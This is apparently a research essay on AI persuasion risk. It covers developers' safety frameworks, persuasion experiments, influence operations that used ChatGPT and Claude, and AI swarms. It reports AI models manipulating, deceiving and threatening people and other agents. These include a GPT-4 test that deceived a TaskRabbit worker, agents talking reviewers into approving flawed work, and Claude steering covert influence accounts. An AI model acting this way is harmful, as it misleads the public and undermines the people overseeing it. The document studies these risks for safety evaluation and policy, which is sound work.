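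Persuasion might fail the new criteria for several reasons. A propaganda campaign rarely kills anyone directly, governments could already hire rooms full of writers in 2021, and opinions that shift can shift back. But a stolen election may be impossible to remedy for years. OpenAI's idea of severity had also changed very little, since the 2023 version already defined catastrophe as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severe harm to many people. Under that definition, the company had included persuasion and warned that a "high" model "could dramatically affect elections and democratic outcomes". So the definition of harm can't explain the removal by itself. The new criteria, or a change in OpenAI's judgement about how much models add to existing propaganda, must explain much of it.

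The new version still covered resource acquisition but gave it lower priority. OpenAI split model autonomy into three parts and gave self-improvement the most attention. Autonomous replication, which includes acquiring the resources to keep operating and grow, became a "research category", meaning that OpenAI would study it and might raise its priority later. Long-range autonomy, another research category, includes successful social engineering when an attack requires it. Under this framework, OpenAI therefore still planned to study whether a model can trick someone as one step in a cyberattack, but not whether it can persuade millions of people.

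Some critics objected to the removal at the time. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI appeared to be "shifting its approach" and might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update to the framework but objected to a different change. He accused the company of quietly reducing its commitments by ending a requirement to test fine-tuned models.

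### Google and the EU go the other way

Google moved in the opposite direction within months. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a report from the middle of that year, described tests covering weapons, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and deceptive alignment, which is a model's ability to hide its real aims. The tests did not cover manipulation, even though Google had tested the first Gemini models for persuasion. In September, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour substantially and systematically in high-stakes contexts, and severe harm could reasonably result. Google must then review the case that the model is safe before releasing it.

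The company told Axios that it had developed new evaluations for this (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). In March, Google DeepMind (2026) still called the level exploratory. It described an experiment that measured how well a model manipulates people and how often it tries, with a comparison group that had no contact with an AI. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) keeps harmful manipulation in its section on misuse.

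The code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act covers manipulation. METR wrote an example of the safety framework that a company might publish under the code, based mainly on the code's third draft. The example lists four risks: cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI then published a framework for the EU code and a Californian law, with the same four risks. Persuasion had returned to OpenAI's official documents as "harmful manipulation", probably because of the European rules.

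Manipulation has a much weaker position at OpenAI than it did in 2023. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has three tiers of severity for each of the three other risks but none for manipulation, and the company calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory". Before releasing a model, OpenAI estimates how likely and how severe the other three harms are. It is still working out how to do this for manipulation.

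| Document | What it covers | Threshold | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Convincing people to change their beliefs or act on them | "High": as effective as a "country-wide change agent" | No release above "medium" |
| OpenAI, 2025 | No persuasion category | None | Usage rules and investigations of misuse |
| Flynn and colleagues, 2025 | Misuse of a model to change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" | Safety review before release |
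| OpenAI, for the EU and California | "Strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations and election interference | None yet | Monitoring after release |

None of these documents sets a threshold for how large an audience a model can win. Google's definition is limited to changes "over the course of interactions with the model", which describes a chatbot much better than a social media account whose followers only see its posts. OpenAI's latest wording comes closest, because it refers to influence operations, which need an audience.

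### Thresholds or monitoring

Because a model is only one part of an influence campaign, OpenAI argues that safeguards around the whole system, such as monitoring for misuse after release, suit many of these risks better than tests beforehand. A laboratory test can establish that a model writes convincing posts, but not who will use them, how many accounts that person controls or whether a platform will show the posts to anyone. Investigators who see a real campaign can find out at least some of this. Writing convincing posts is also useful to charities and public health agencies, so a developer can't simply remove the ability.

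But monitoring begins only after release, when a campaign may already have reached its audience, and it works best for models that run on the developer's own servers. Anyone can download an open model, remove its safeguards and run it in private. The UK AI Security Institute found that smaller open models trained to persuade could rival larger, more expensive ones. OpenAI's investigators would never see a campaign that used such a model unless it also used an OpenAI product.

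The same finding complicates the case for thresholds. If a small open model can catch up with modest extra training, a rule that delays one company's best model will not stop a determined propagandist. The rule might still gain time, and it would require the company to look for the capability and report what it found.

The companies mostly decide for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold, so the thresholds may not bind them much. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomes the latest changes but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, makes a similar complaint about OpenAI and finds the sections on safeguards too vague to commit the company to much. Restoring persuasion to the list would achieve little if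 OpenAI could define the test, grade it and interpret the result itself.

Choosing a threshold also poses a practical problem. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports success rates of 82.2% to 98.8% for six recent models that tried to reverse attitudes, so almost any threshold on that measure would catch all of them or none. The average size of the shift separates the models better, with Gemini 3 Pro's nearly twice that of GPT-5.2. But neither figure measures how many people a model can reach. Chen and colleagues estimated that their chatbot, which was persuasive in a survey, changed only about four minds when they had to advertise for an audience.

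That gap is the best argument for monitoring, since a persuasion score alone is a poor guide to harm. It is a much weaker argument against testing before release. A developer could measure whether an agent can attract an audience, and OpenAI has thresholds for cyberattacks even though those also depend on conditions outside the model, such as how well the victims defend themselves. The harder objection is that a realistic audience test needs real people. Shevlane and colleagues had already warned in 2023 that tests of dangerous capabilities can themselves cause harm. They gave a small example from the evaluation of GPT-4, in which ARC Evals used the model to write deceptive messages to a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit. An audience test would do something like this to thousands of people at once, unless its designers found a way to make the agent honest without making the result meaningless.

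## Persuasion tests and what they leave out, 2023–2026

Developers have mostly tested persuasion on a smaller scale, which avoids the need to find thousands of real people. In the early tests, one model tried to influence another, or human raters compared written arguments. Later experiments measured whether a conversation with a chatbot changed people's minds, and by 2026 they had shown that AI models are more persuasive than expert humans in text. But nearly everyone in these experiments was paid to take part, so the results don't show whether a chatbot can get people's attention.

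### OpenAI's games and ratings

OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) describes two games that OpenAI used to test new models while persuasion was still one of its risk categories. In MakeMeSay, which works like Google DeepMind's Make-me-say, the tested model succeeds if its unsuspecting partner, the older OpenAI model GPT-4o, says the keyword. In MakeMePay, the tested model plays a con artist, and GPT-4o plays someone who has just received $100 and should spend it rationally. OpenAI ran 1,000 of these conversations for each model it compared and recorded how often the con artist got a payment and what share of the available money it took.

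One MakeMePay score can rise while the other falls. With its safeguards on, o1 got a payment in 27% of conversations and took 4% of the money, or about $15 per payment. Without them, it got a payment in 24% of conversations but took 5% of the money, or about $21 per payment. Neither score is good evidence of how people would respond, because GPT-4o, which played the payer, had no real use for the money.

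A third test used posts and replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with about 4 million members where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award it a "delta". OpenAI took old posts and persuasive human replies and had its models write their own replies to the posts. Human evaluators then read a post with one reply and rated the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5.

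OpenAI converted these ratings into a percentile, which is the probability that a randomly chosen model reply gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen human one. For o1 and three other models it was roughly 80 to 90, and OpenAI would have considered anything above 95 clearly superhuman. A percentile of 85 does not mean that the model changes 85% of minds, and it doesn't show how much higher its replies were rated. If every human reply earned a 3, the model would be at the 100th percentile whether its replies all earned a 4 or all earned a 5.

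The bigger problem is that the evaluators judged how persuasive a reply looked. The people who posted the opinions never saw the models' replies, so nobody knows whether they would have awarded a delta. Other researchers later tested AI replies on the live forum without its members' consent. Chen and colleagues criticised OpenAI for relying on such ratings, because earlier research had found that perceived persuasiveness rarely matches a message's actual effect.

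OpenAI's fourth test came closest to what a social media account does. Raters saw two short political posts by different models and picked the more persuasive one, as if they were reading both on social media. Some prompts asked the models to optimise for virality. Without safeguards, o1 won 47.1% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, so the newer model was no better. But the raters had to read both posts, whereas people on a real feed can scroll past them.

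OpenAI's January 2025 *o3-mini system card* lists the same four tests and the same "medium" rating for persuasion. OpenAI dropped the category three months later.

### Measuring a change of mind

A randomised experiment measures persuasion more directly. The details vary, but the usual steps are as follows.

1. Participants rate their agreement with a statement, such as a proposed policy, from 0 to 100.
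2. A computer assigns each person at random to a treatment group or a control group. The treatment group talks with a chatbot that argues for the statement. The control group has a neutral conversation or none.
3. Everyone rates the statement again.
4. The researchers subtract the control group's average final rating from the treatment group's, usually after adjusting for the first ratings.
5. Weeks or months later, they ask again to see how much of the effect is left.

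Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so a difference between them at the end must come from the conversation or from chance. A control group is needed because people's answers drift even if nobody argues with them. Suppose both groups start at 40, and the treatment group ends at 52 and the control group at 43. The treatment group rose by 12 points and the control group by 3, so the persuasion effect is 9 points.

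A 9-point effect on this scale is an average shift, not the share of people who changed sides. Everyone might have moved 9 points without crossing the midpoint, or a few people might have moved a long way. Chen and colleagues often report the share of people who support a policy instead, which is closer to what matters in a vote. Other teams report average agreement, so comparing effect sizes across experiments is risky without checking the unit.

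### Facts, true or not

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for about nine minutes on average. The most persuasive commercial model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, raised average agreement by 11.8 points. In a follow-up of an earlier GPT-4o experiment, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month.

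Some participants read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation. Conversations were 41% more persuasive than messages with GPT-4o and 52% more with GPT-4.5, which implies that a message alone shifted opinions by about 7 points. The message result is more relevant to a social media account, since most followers read posts and never reply.

The team also varied how it built and instructed the models.

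| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic prompt to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| A second model that picks the most promising of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

The last row was surprising because an earlier experiment had made personal information look crucial. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, a 2024 working paper published in a journal in 2025), people debated a live opponent online without knowing whether it was a human or GPT-4. GPT-4 did best when it had personal information about the participant. Without it, GPT-4 still did better than the human opponents, but the gap could have been chance (p = 0.31, meaning that a gap at least that large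 would appear 31% of the time if there were no real difference).

The review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) took this as a sign that personalisation was crucial to GPT-4's performance. That conclusion is stronger than the result supports, because a clear advantage in one condition and an unclear one in another do not establish that the two conditions differ. Hackenburg and colleagues compared personalised with unpersonalised conversations directly, in a far larger sample, and none of their three personalisation methods gained more than a point. Their estimate is probably the better guide, although the two experiments differed in the model, the format and the kind of personal information used.

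Facts seem to account for most of the persuasive effect. The more checkable claims a model made, the more persuasive it tended to be, by about 0.3 points per claim. When the team told GPT-4o to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other prompts.

Many of the claims were wrong. The team assessed the accuracy of 466,769 of them and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) describes this as a trade-off in which the most persuasive arguments tend to be the least accurate. One plausible reason is that a model that has to keep producing claims runs out of well-supported ones. A false claim has no consequences for the model in a one-off conversation, but when an account posts in public, readers can check its claims and correct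 it publicly. The same tactic might therefore lose the account followers, which an experiment with private conversations could not detect.

### Voters and manipulation

People's preferences between candidates seem harder to shift than their views on policies. During elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with a model that argued for one of the top two candidates (*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*). More than 2,000 people took part in the American experiment. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that talking for about six minutes with a model that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

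That effect is still larger than video advertisements typically achieve, and Lin and colleagues found that roughly a third of it lasted over a month. Nature Asia (2025) points out that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. This gave them a chance to resist, but they had also agreed to listen, which few voters would do for a campaign they oppose.

Google DeepMind has studied manipulation, which it defines as influence that works by getting around someone's ability to reason. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. One group read cards with one-sided information. The other two groups talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as getting the person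 to oppose the policy. With one of these groups, the model had instructions to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear and false urgency. With the other, it had only the goal and an instruction not to deceive.

Afterwards, participants made choices that seemed to have real consequences, such as giving part of their bonus to a campaign group. The group was fictitious, and the researchers told participants this at the end.

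In the policy experiments, 30.3% of the model's responses contained a manipulative technique when it was told to manipulate, and 8.8% when it was given only the goal. The two versions were about equally effective, so counting manipulative messages is a poor way to predict how many people a model will sway. Both versions were better than the cards at changing views and at getting people to agree to sign a petition, but neither clearly increased donations.

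The results also varied by topic and country. On food supplements, the model given only a goal strengthened people's existing preferences less than the cards did. Outcomes in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Most other persuasion experiments recruited people in rich Western countries, so their results may not apply to an account with followers worldwide.

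Some benchmarks measure only whether a model tries to persuade. In *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), an AI judge scores each message from 0 to 100 for how far it tries to persuade, whether or not anyone changes their mind. An update, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, covers models from late 2025. On harmful topics, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 tried to persuade less than 10% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro almost never refused. These tests are useful for checking a developer's safeguards, but a model that always tries to persuade may be very bad at it.

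### Better than the experts

Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that chatbots were only about as persuasive as campaign advertisements, but that finding was soon out of date. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people. In their first experiment, support for giving illegal immigrants in-state college tuition was 20.3 percentage points higher than in the control group among people who chatted with a model, and 13.5 points higher among those who watched a video of a human advocate. On the minimum wage, the differences were 13.6 and about 5.9 points, but the 5.9 is an adjusted estimate from the 2025 experiment because the new video failed to load.

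Chen, Kalla and Le attribute the gain to the models' greater general ability. That may partly explain it, but the prompts had also changed, and the chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words per conversation, up from fewer than 300 in 2025. Another 2026 experiment suggests that the extra words could account for much of the gain.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI models against skilled debaters and experienced canvassers. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

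| Persuader | Effect on average agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

Speed and length explain most of the AI's lead. The debaters took 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers made it write at the debaters' speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had made things up.

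An agent that replies to strangers on X in 50 words would lose this advantage over a skilled human but, unlike the human, could write to thousands of people at once.

The effects also faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, mostly about ten months after the conversation. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Someone who wants a lasting change of opinion would probably have to reach the same people repeatedly, which an account with followers can do. It is still unknown whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, and Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future research.

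### From opinions to actions

An agent that needs money or helpers has to get people to act. In the last of the four experiments with human experts, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a control group, and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence. When participants got another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the conversations with canvassers nor those with Claude had a detectable effect on what they gave.

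In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions with their name and email address. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, a conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

The models that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. In the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type. With so few combinations, a modest correlation could have been missed, but the second experiment had a similar result. Its fact-heavy approach was among the best at changing opinions but the worst of eight at getting signatures, with an effect of 16.2 points. A prompt that let the model mix all the approaches got the most signatures, with an effect of 23.7 points.

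The two effects also came mainly from different people. Opinions changed mostly among those who had not supported the cause, while most of the extra signatures came from those who already had. People tend to follow accounts they like, so an account may change the minds of few of its followers and still get many of them to act. The actions in these experiments took little effort, though, and signing a lease for an AI is a much bigger commitment.

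### Agents that influence other agents

An account's audience may include other AI agents, some of which can spend money or change files. In a 2025 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, each model tried to steer a simulated voter towards or away from a position, and nearly all succeeded more than half the time. OpenAI's o4-mini always played the voter, so the scores depend heavily on how easy that model is to steer.

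Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, used more realistic tasks and told one agent to influence another by persuasion, deception or threats. When two agents negotiated a meeting time for their users, deception improved the influencing agent's result by almost 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Persuasion and threats gained little overall, because more negotiations ended without a deal. In another task, two agents did research side by side and shared a forum. When one was told to persuade the other, it got its colleague to change research direction 21 percentage points more often than in ordinary runs. In three further tasks, agents talked a reviewing agent into approving work it should have rejected.

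These results mean that an account could have influence even if few humans read it. But the second agent in each task already had a reason to deal with the first, whereas an agent on a social network can ignore a stranger as easily as a person can.

### The price of attention

Chen and colleagues (2025) estimated what chatbot persuasion would cost a real campaign. They included the cost of exposure, the "receive" step in Zaller's model, which most persuasion experiments leave out. Besides the $1 advertisement, they recruited people for chatbot conversations in two other ways. They assumed the same lasting effect of 5 points for all three, or one extra supporter for every 20 conversations.

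| Method | Cost of one exposure | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, through an advertisement on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific, a site for paid survey participants | $2.39 | $48 |
| Campaign video on YouTube | $0.05 | $100 |

Running the model costs only about 5 cents per conversation, so almost all of the chatbot's cost comes from getting people's attention. The cheapest source of people, Prolific, has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, and talking to all of them would yield roughly 5,500 supporters. Chen and colleagues estimate that a month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and yield 21,000 supporters.

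The comparison between $48 and $100 is much less reliable than it looks because the ranking depends on two assumptions, both of which Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The first is that a video keeps only 1% of its survey effect when it runs as a real advertisement. That was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked. The median was 14%, at which the video would cost about $7 per person persuaded. The second assumption is that the chatbot keeps 100% of its survey effect in the real world. If it kept 14%, even the cheapest chatbot method would cost about $340 per person persuaded.

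Better models only partly reduce these costs. In the 2026 experiment, the immediate effect on the tuition question was about 20 points, up from 13. If it fades at the same rate, nearly 8 points would remain after five weeks, and the price on Prolific would fall from $48 to about $31.

An example with invented numbers shows why attention matters so much. Suppose it costs $5 to gain a person's attention and $0.50 to run the conversation, and that conversations have a 5-point effect. Then the cost per person persuaded is

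($5 + $0.50) / 0.05 = $110.

If attention is free, it is

$0.50 / 0.05 = $10.

A model twice as persuasive that still had to pay for attention would bring the cost down only to $55.

The obvious reply is that an agent with an audience already has cheap attention. It had to win its followers at some point, but it can spread that cost over everything it posts afterwards. The ability to attract people and the ability to persuade them then multiply:

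people persuaded = audience × share who engage × persuasion effect.

An agent that doubles both its audience and the share of that audience it persuades will persuade four times as many people. A developer that tests only persuasion could miss most of this increase.

Audience size also varies far more than persuasiveness does. The AI models in the 2026 experiment were less than three times as persuasive as random online workers, while Truth Terminal had more than 3,000 times as many followers as the leading account in Social Arena. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (Tappin, 2025) argues more generally that researchers have focused too much on the effect per person and too little on how many people a message reaches.

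It would still be a mistake to multiply a follower count by an effect from a survey. Many followers never see a given post, and those who do may glance at it for a second, whereas the participants in these experiments read for minutes. If an agent has 10,000 followers and 2% of them are willing to have a real conversation, a 5-point effect gives

10,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 10 people.

At $0.50 per conversation, 200 conversations cost $100, or $10 per person persuaded, which is cheap. To persuade 10,000 people at the same rates, the agent would need 10 million followers.

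## Influence operations and how their reach is graded, 2020–2026

Unlike a persuasion experiment, a propaganda campaign has to find its own audience. OpenAI and Anthropic have described many covert campaigns that used their models to write posts, articles and comments. These are the largest collection of real cases in which accounts posting AI-written text tried to win people over. People chose the targets and the message every time, so the campaigns are poor evidence of what an agent could do alone, but better evidence of how hard it is to get strangers' attention, even with nearly unlimited fluent text.

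### The Breakout Scale

Investigators usually can't tell whether a campaign has changed anyone's mind. Nimmo (2020) points out in *The Breakout Scale* that they rarely know what the operators wanted, often find a campaign halfway through, and can't separate its effect from everything else that shapes opinion. View counts are also incomplete. News outlets reported that up to 126 million Americans could have seen Facebook posts by the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a Russian organisation that ran fake accounts, but that figure left out every other platform and didn't show how often each person saw the posts.

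Nimmo's alternative sorts influence operations into six categories. It relies on the fact that a message can't change a community without reaching it. An investigator finds where the operators first posted the message, called the insertion point, and then looks for breakouts, in which the message spreads organically to a new community.

1. The message stays in one community on one platform. In 2017 a Polish campaign against political protesters produced 15,000 tweets in a few minutes and had fallen silent within a couple of hours.
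2. The message spreads to several communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without spreading on any of them. Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese network, had hundreds of accounts on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, but only its own accounts reacted to its posts.
3. The message spreads through several communities on several platforms. The QAnon conspiracy theory did this before the mainstream media covered it. Campaigns seldom stay in this category, because anything that popular tends to attract reporters.
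4. Mainstream media pick it up. Reuters briefly reported a false story about Qatar's World Cup preparations that came from a fake website run by an Iranian campaign.
5. A celebrity or politician repeats it. The musician Roger Waters, for example, repeated a false claim that the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue group, were fake.
6. It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence. In 2016, Russian military intelligence stole emails from the Democratic National Committee, and their release led several senior officials to resign.

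The grade describes potential impact at one moment, so a high grade does not require success. In May 2016 the IRA secretly organised two opposing rallies in Houston and invited one side to bring guns. Fewer than a dozen people came to that rally and about 60 to the other, and nobody was hurt. Nimmo still puts the episode in Category Six, because anyone who had discovered the plan beforehand would have needed to act urgently. The scale is partly for deciding which campaigns to deal with first, so it is less suitable for measuring how much influence somebody gained.

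### Grading one campaign

Nimmo later joined OpenAI and co-wrote its October 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, which grades a Russian campaign called Stop News. The campaign's operators used ChatGPT to write articles and video scripts that praised Russia's role in Africa and criticised France, the United States and Ukraine. An AI-generated newsreader presented some of the videos.

The campaign had its own websites and accounts on three platforms, so it was at least in Category Two. To reach a higher category, it needed people outside the campaign to spread its content.

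| Platform | Followers | Response |
|---|---|---|
| X | 172 | At most 4 reposts of any post |
| TikTok | About 1,900 | 56 videos with 87 to 63,300 views each and 105 likes on average |
| YouTube | About 1,900 | 50 videos with 126 to 37,000 views each, about 255,000 in total |

OpenAI found no sign that anyone had reshared the videos or that the press had cited them, and chose Category Two. A year earlier it had chosen Category Three only because several British websites seemed to be helping the campaign willingly, as partners. The French agency VIGINUM and other researchers then found that the operators had probably added material to those sites without the administrators' knowledge.

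Views hardly affected the grade, which depends much more on the number of platforms. The YouTube channel had about three times as many views as Claude's account in Social Arena, and 25 times as many followers as the contest's leading account. An agent with an account only on X cannot get above Category Two unless the press, a celebrity or users of another platform pick up its posts, so its grade partly reflects how many accounts its operator opened.

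### What the companies found

Six reports from April 2025 to September 2026 describe 24 campaigns. Anthropic published two of the reports, *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) and *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). OpenAI published the other four: *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), the report on Stop News, and a June 2025 report with the same title as the Stop News report.

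| Report | Cat. 1 | Cat. 2 | Cat. 3 | Cat. 4 | No grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OpenAI, June 2025 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

Of the 21 graded campaigns, 13 were in the bottom two categories and none reached the top two. Tweets from a campaign probably linked to Iran typically got 150 to 350 views and no reactions, according to OpenAI's June 2025 report. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, and Anthropic saw little response from real readers. A person linked to Chinese law enforcement recorded that their unit had made more than 50,000 posts on Western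 platforms. Fewer than 150, or 0.3%, received over 300 shares or comments.

Some of the larger engagement numbers are hard to trust. Two TikTok videos from a Chinese campaign had a total of 25,000 likes, but the operators had generated 220 comments for one of the videos, more than the 199 that TikTok displayed. OpenAI put this campaign at the low end of Category Three, provided the engagement was real.

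The three campaigns in Category Four seem to have reached it through news sites and radio rather than by attracting an audience. One defended an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina, and its Facebook posts typically got fewer than ten reactions. Another published commentary on African politics under the name of an academic who apparently does not exist. OpenAI placed both at the low end of Category Four because news sites had published their articles. The third campaign broadcast daily on a radio station in the Central African Republic that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had reportedly created and funded. Nimmo defines a breakout as organic spread, so an article that the operators place themselves, or a broadcast on a friendly station, is arguably another insertion point rather than a breakout.

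The companies also seem to apply the scale differently. Anthropic put a Bangladeshi fake-news operation in Category Three because matching videos had appeared on several channels across Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, although it found no evidence of a wider audience. By Nimmo's definition that is Category Two, unless the channels belonged to outsiders who chose to post the videos. The grades are good enough to show that most campaigns stayed small, but a one-category difference between two companies' reports means little.

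### Same prompt, different audiences

The best evidence about what attracts an audience comes from Rybar, a pro-Russian network with about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel. Someone linked to the network asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt, and OpenAI found that six X accounts had each posted one of them. Views per tweet ranged from 57 to more than 150,000.

The tweet with the most views came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, and the tweet with the fewest came from an account with 827. The first tweet got about 2,600 times as many views as the second, and its account had about 700 times as many followers, so views per follower differed by a factor of less than four. Wording, timing or luck could easily explain that difference. OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably mattered more than the fact that an AI had written the tweets.

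This comparison shows that it would be misleading to credit ChatGPT with 150,000 views. Most of that reach came from the account's existing followers, and the same model writing for a new account might have got a few dozen views. The comparison was not a controlled experiment, since the texts differed and nobody assigned them to accounts at random.

### When Claude decided what to like

Most of these campaigns used the model mainly as a writer or an assistant. In a campaign that Anthropic described in April 2025, Claude also made some of the decisions that an agent makes. A commercial operator ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries, and each account had a persona with its own political views. Claude decided whether a persona should like, share, comment on or ignore other users' posts, depending on the client's political aims. It also wrote the comments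 in the appropriate language, wrote prompts for image generators and judged the results.

Anthropic calls this kind of use semi-autonomous. Claude made the small decisions, such as which posts to reply to, but the operator had created the personas and was promoting narratives for paying clients.

According to Anthropic, the accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, and none of their content went viral. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) described this as reaching tens of thousands of accounts. But "engaged with" may only mean that the bots liked or commented on those people's posts, which takes very little skill. The 39 Danish bots of 2014 followed people fast enough to contact 30,000 in about five days.

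Anthropic did not grade the campaign or publish how many people replied to or followed the accounts. The campaign used two platforms and had no known breakout, which would put it in Category Two of the Breakout Scale. However, the scale isn't designed to detect long-term engagement, which the operator wanted rather than viral posts. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues more generally that the scale suits campaigns that need to go viral but is of limited use for others.

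Some campaigns need only a very small audience. In one that Anthropic linked to an exiled Iranian opposition movement, the operators told Claude to imitate a real activist and hold live conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know an AI was involved. Anthropic put this campaign in Category Two as well. OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* argues that likes and retweets are the wrong measure for China's operations, which also try to frighten dissidents into silence.

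It is unclear how much Claude's decisions helped the commercial operator. OpenAI linked the campaign to an operator whose accounts it had disrupted in 2024, so the operator had already run such campaigns with a different model. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic compared the accounts' results with and without Claude choosing what to like.

### Could many agents fake a consensus?

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, warns of malicious AI swarms, which it defines as sets of agents that keep lasting identities and memories, coordinate towards shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human oversight, and can work across platforms. None of the 24 campaigns clearly had all of these features.

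Their main concern is that a swarm could make an opinion look much more popular than it is. People rely partly on what others seem to believe, and this is sensible if the others made up their minds independently. Suppose people are twice as likely to endorse a claim when it is true as when it is false. One endorsement then doubles the odds that the claim is true, and ten independent endorsements multiply the odds by

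2¹⁰ = 1,024.

If one operator controls all ten accounts, their endorsements together deserve no more weight than a single one, so the odds should at most double. A reader who thinks the accounts are independent will be far too confident. Mønsted and colleagues found that people were more likely to share a hashtag after seeing it from several accounts, which suggests that a swarm might affect behaviour as well as belief.

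Schroeder and colleagues say these harms depend on how platforms are designed and governed. They also acknowledge that the IRA's 2016 campaign on Twitter had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and that 1% of users saw 70% of its content. They argue that the campaign shows the limits of human operators, who are expensive and slow to learn what works, and that AI could remove those limits.

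The later campaigns give some reason to doubt this. Their operators already had cheap, fluent text in many languages, and most still found few readers. If the main obstacle is distribution, as the Rybar tweets suggest, a thousand new accounts that follow only each other will not overcome it. Operators can instead post comments where people already gather, but this works poorly in large discussions. According to OpenAI, a Philippine marketing company generated several hundred comments for one Facebook news post that received about 23,000, so its share was a few percent at most. In a forum with 50 active members, the same number of comments could have looked like a majority.

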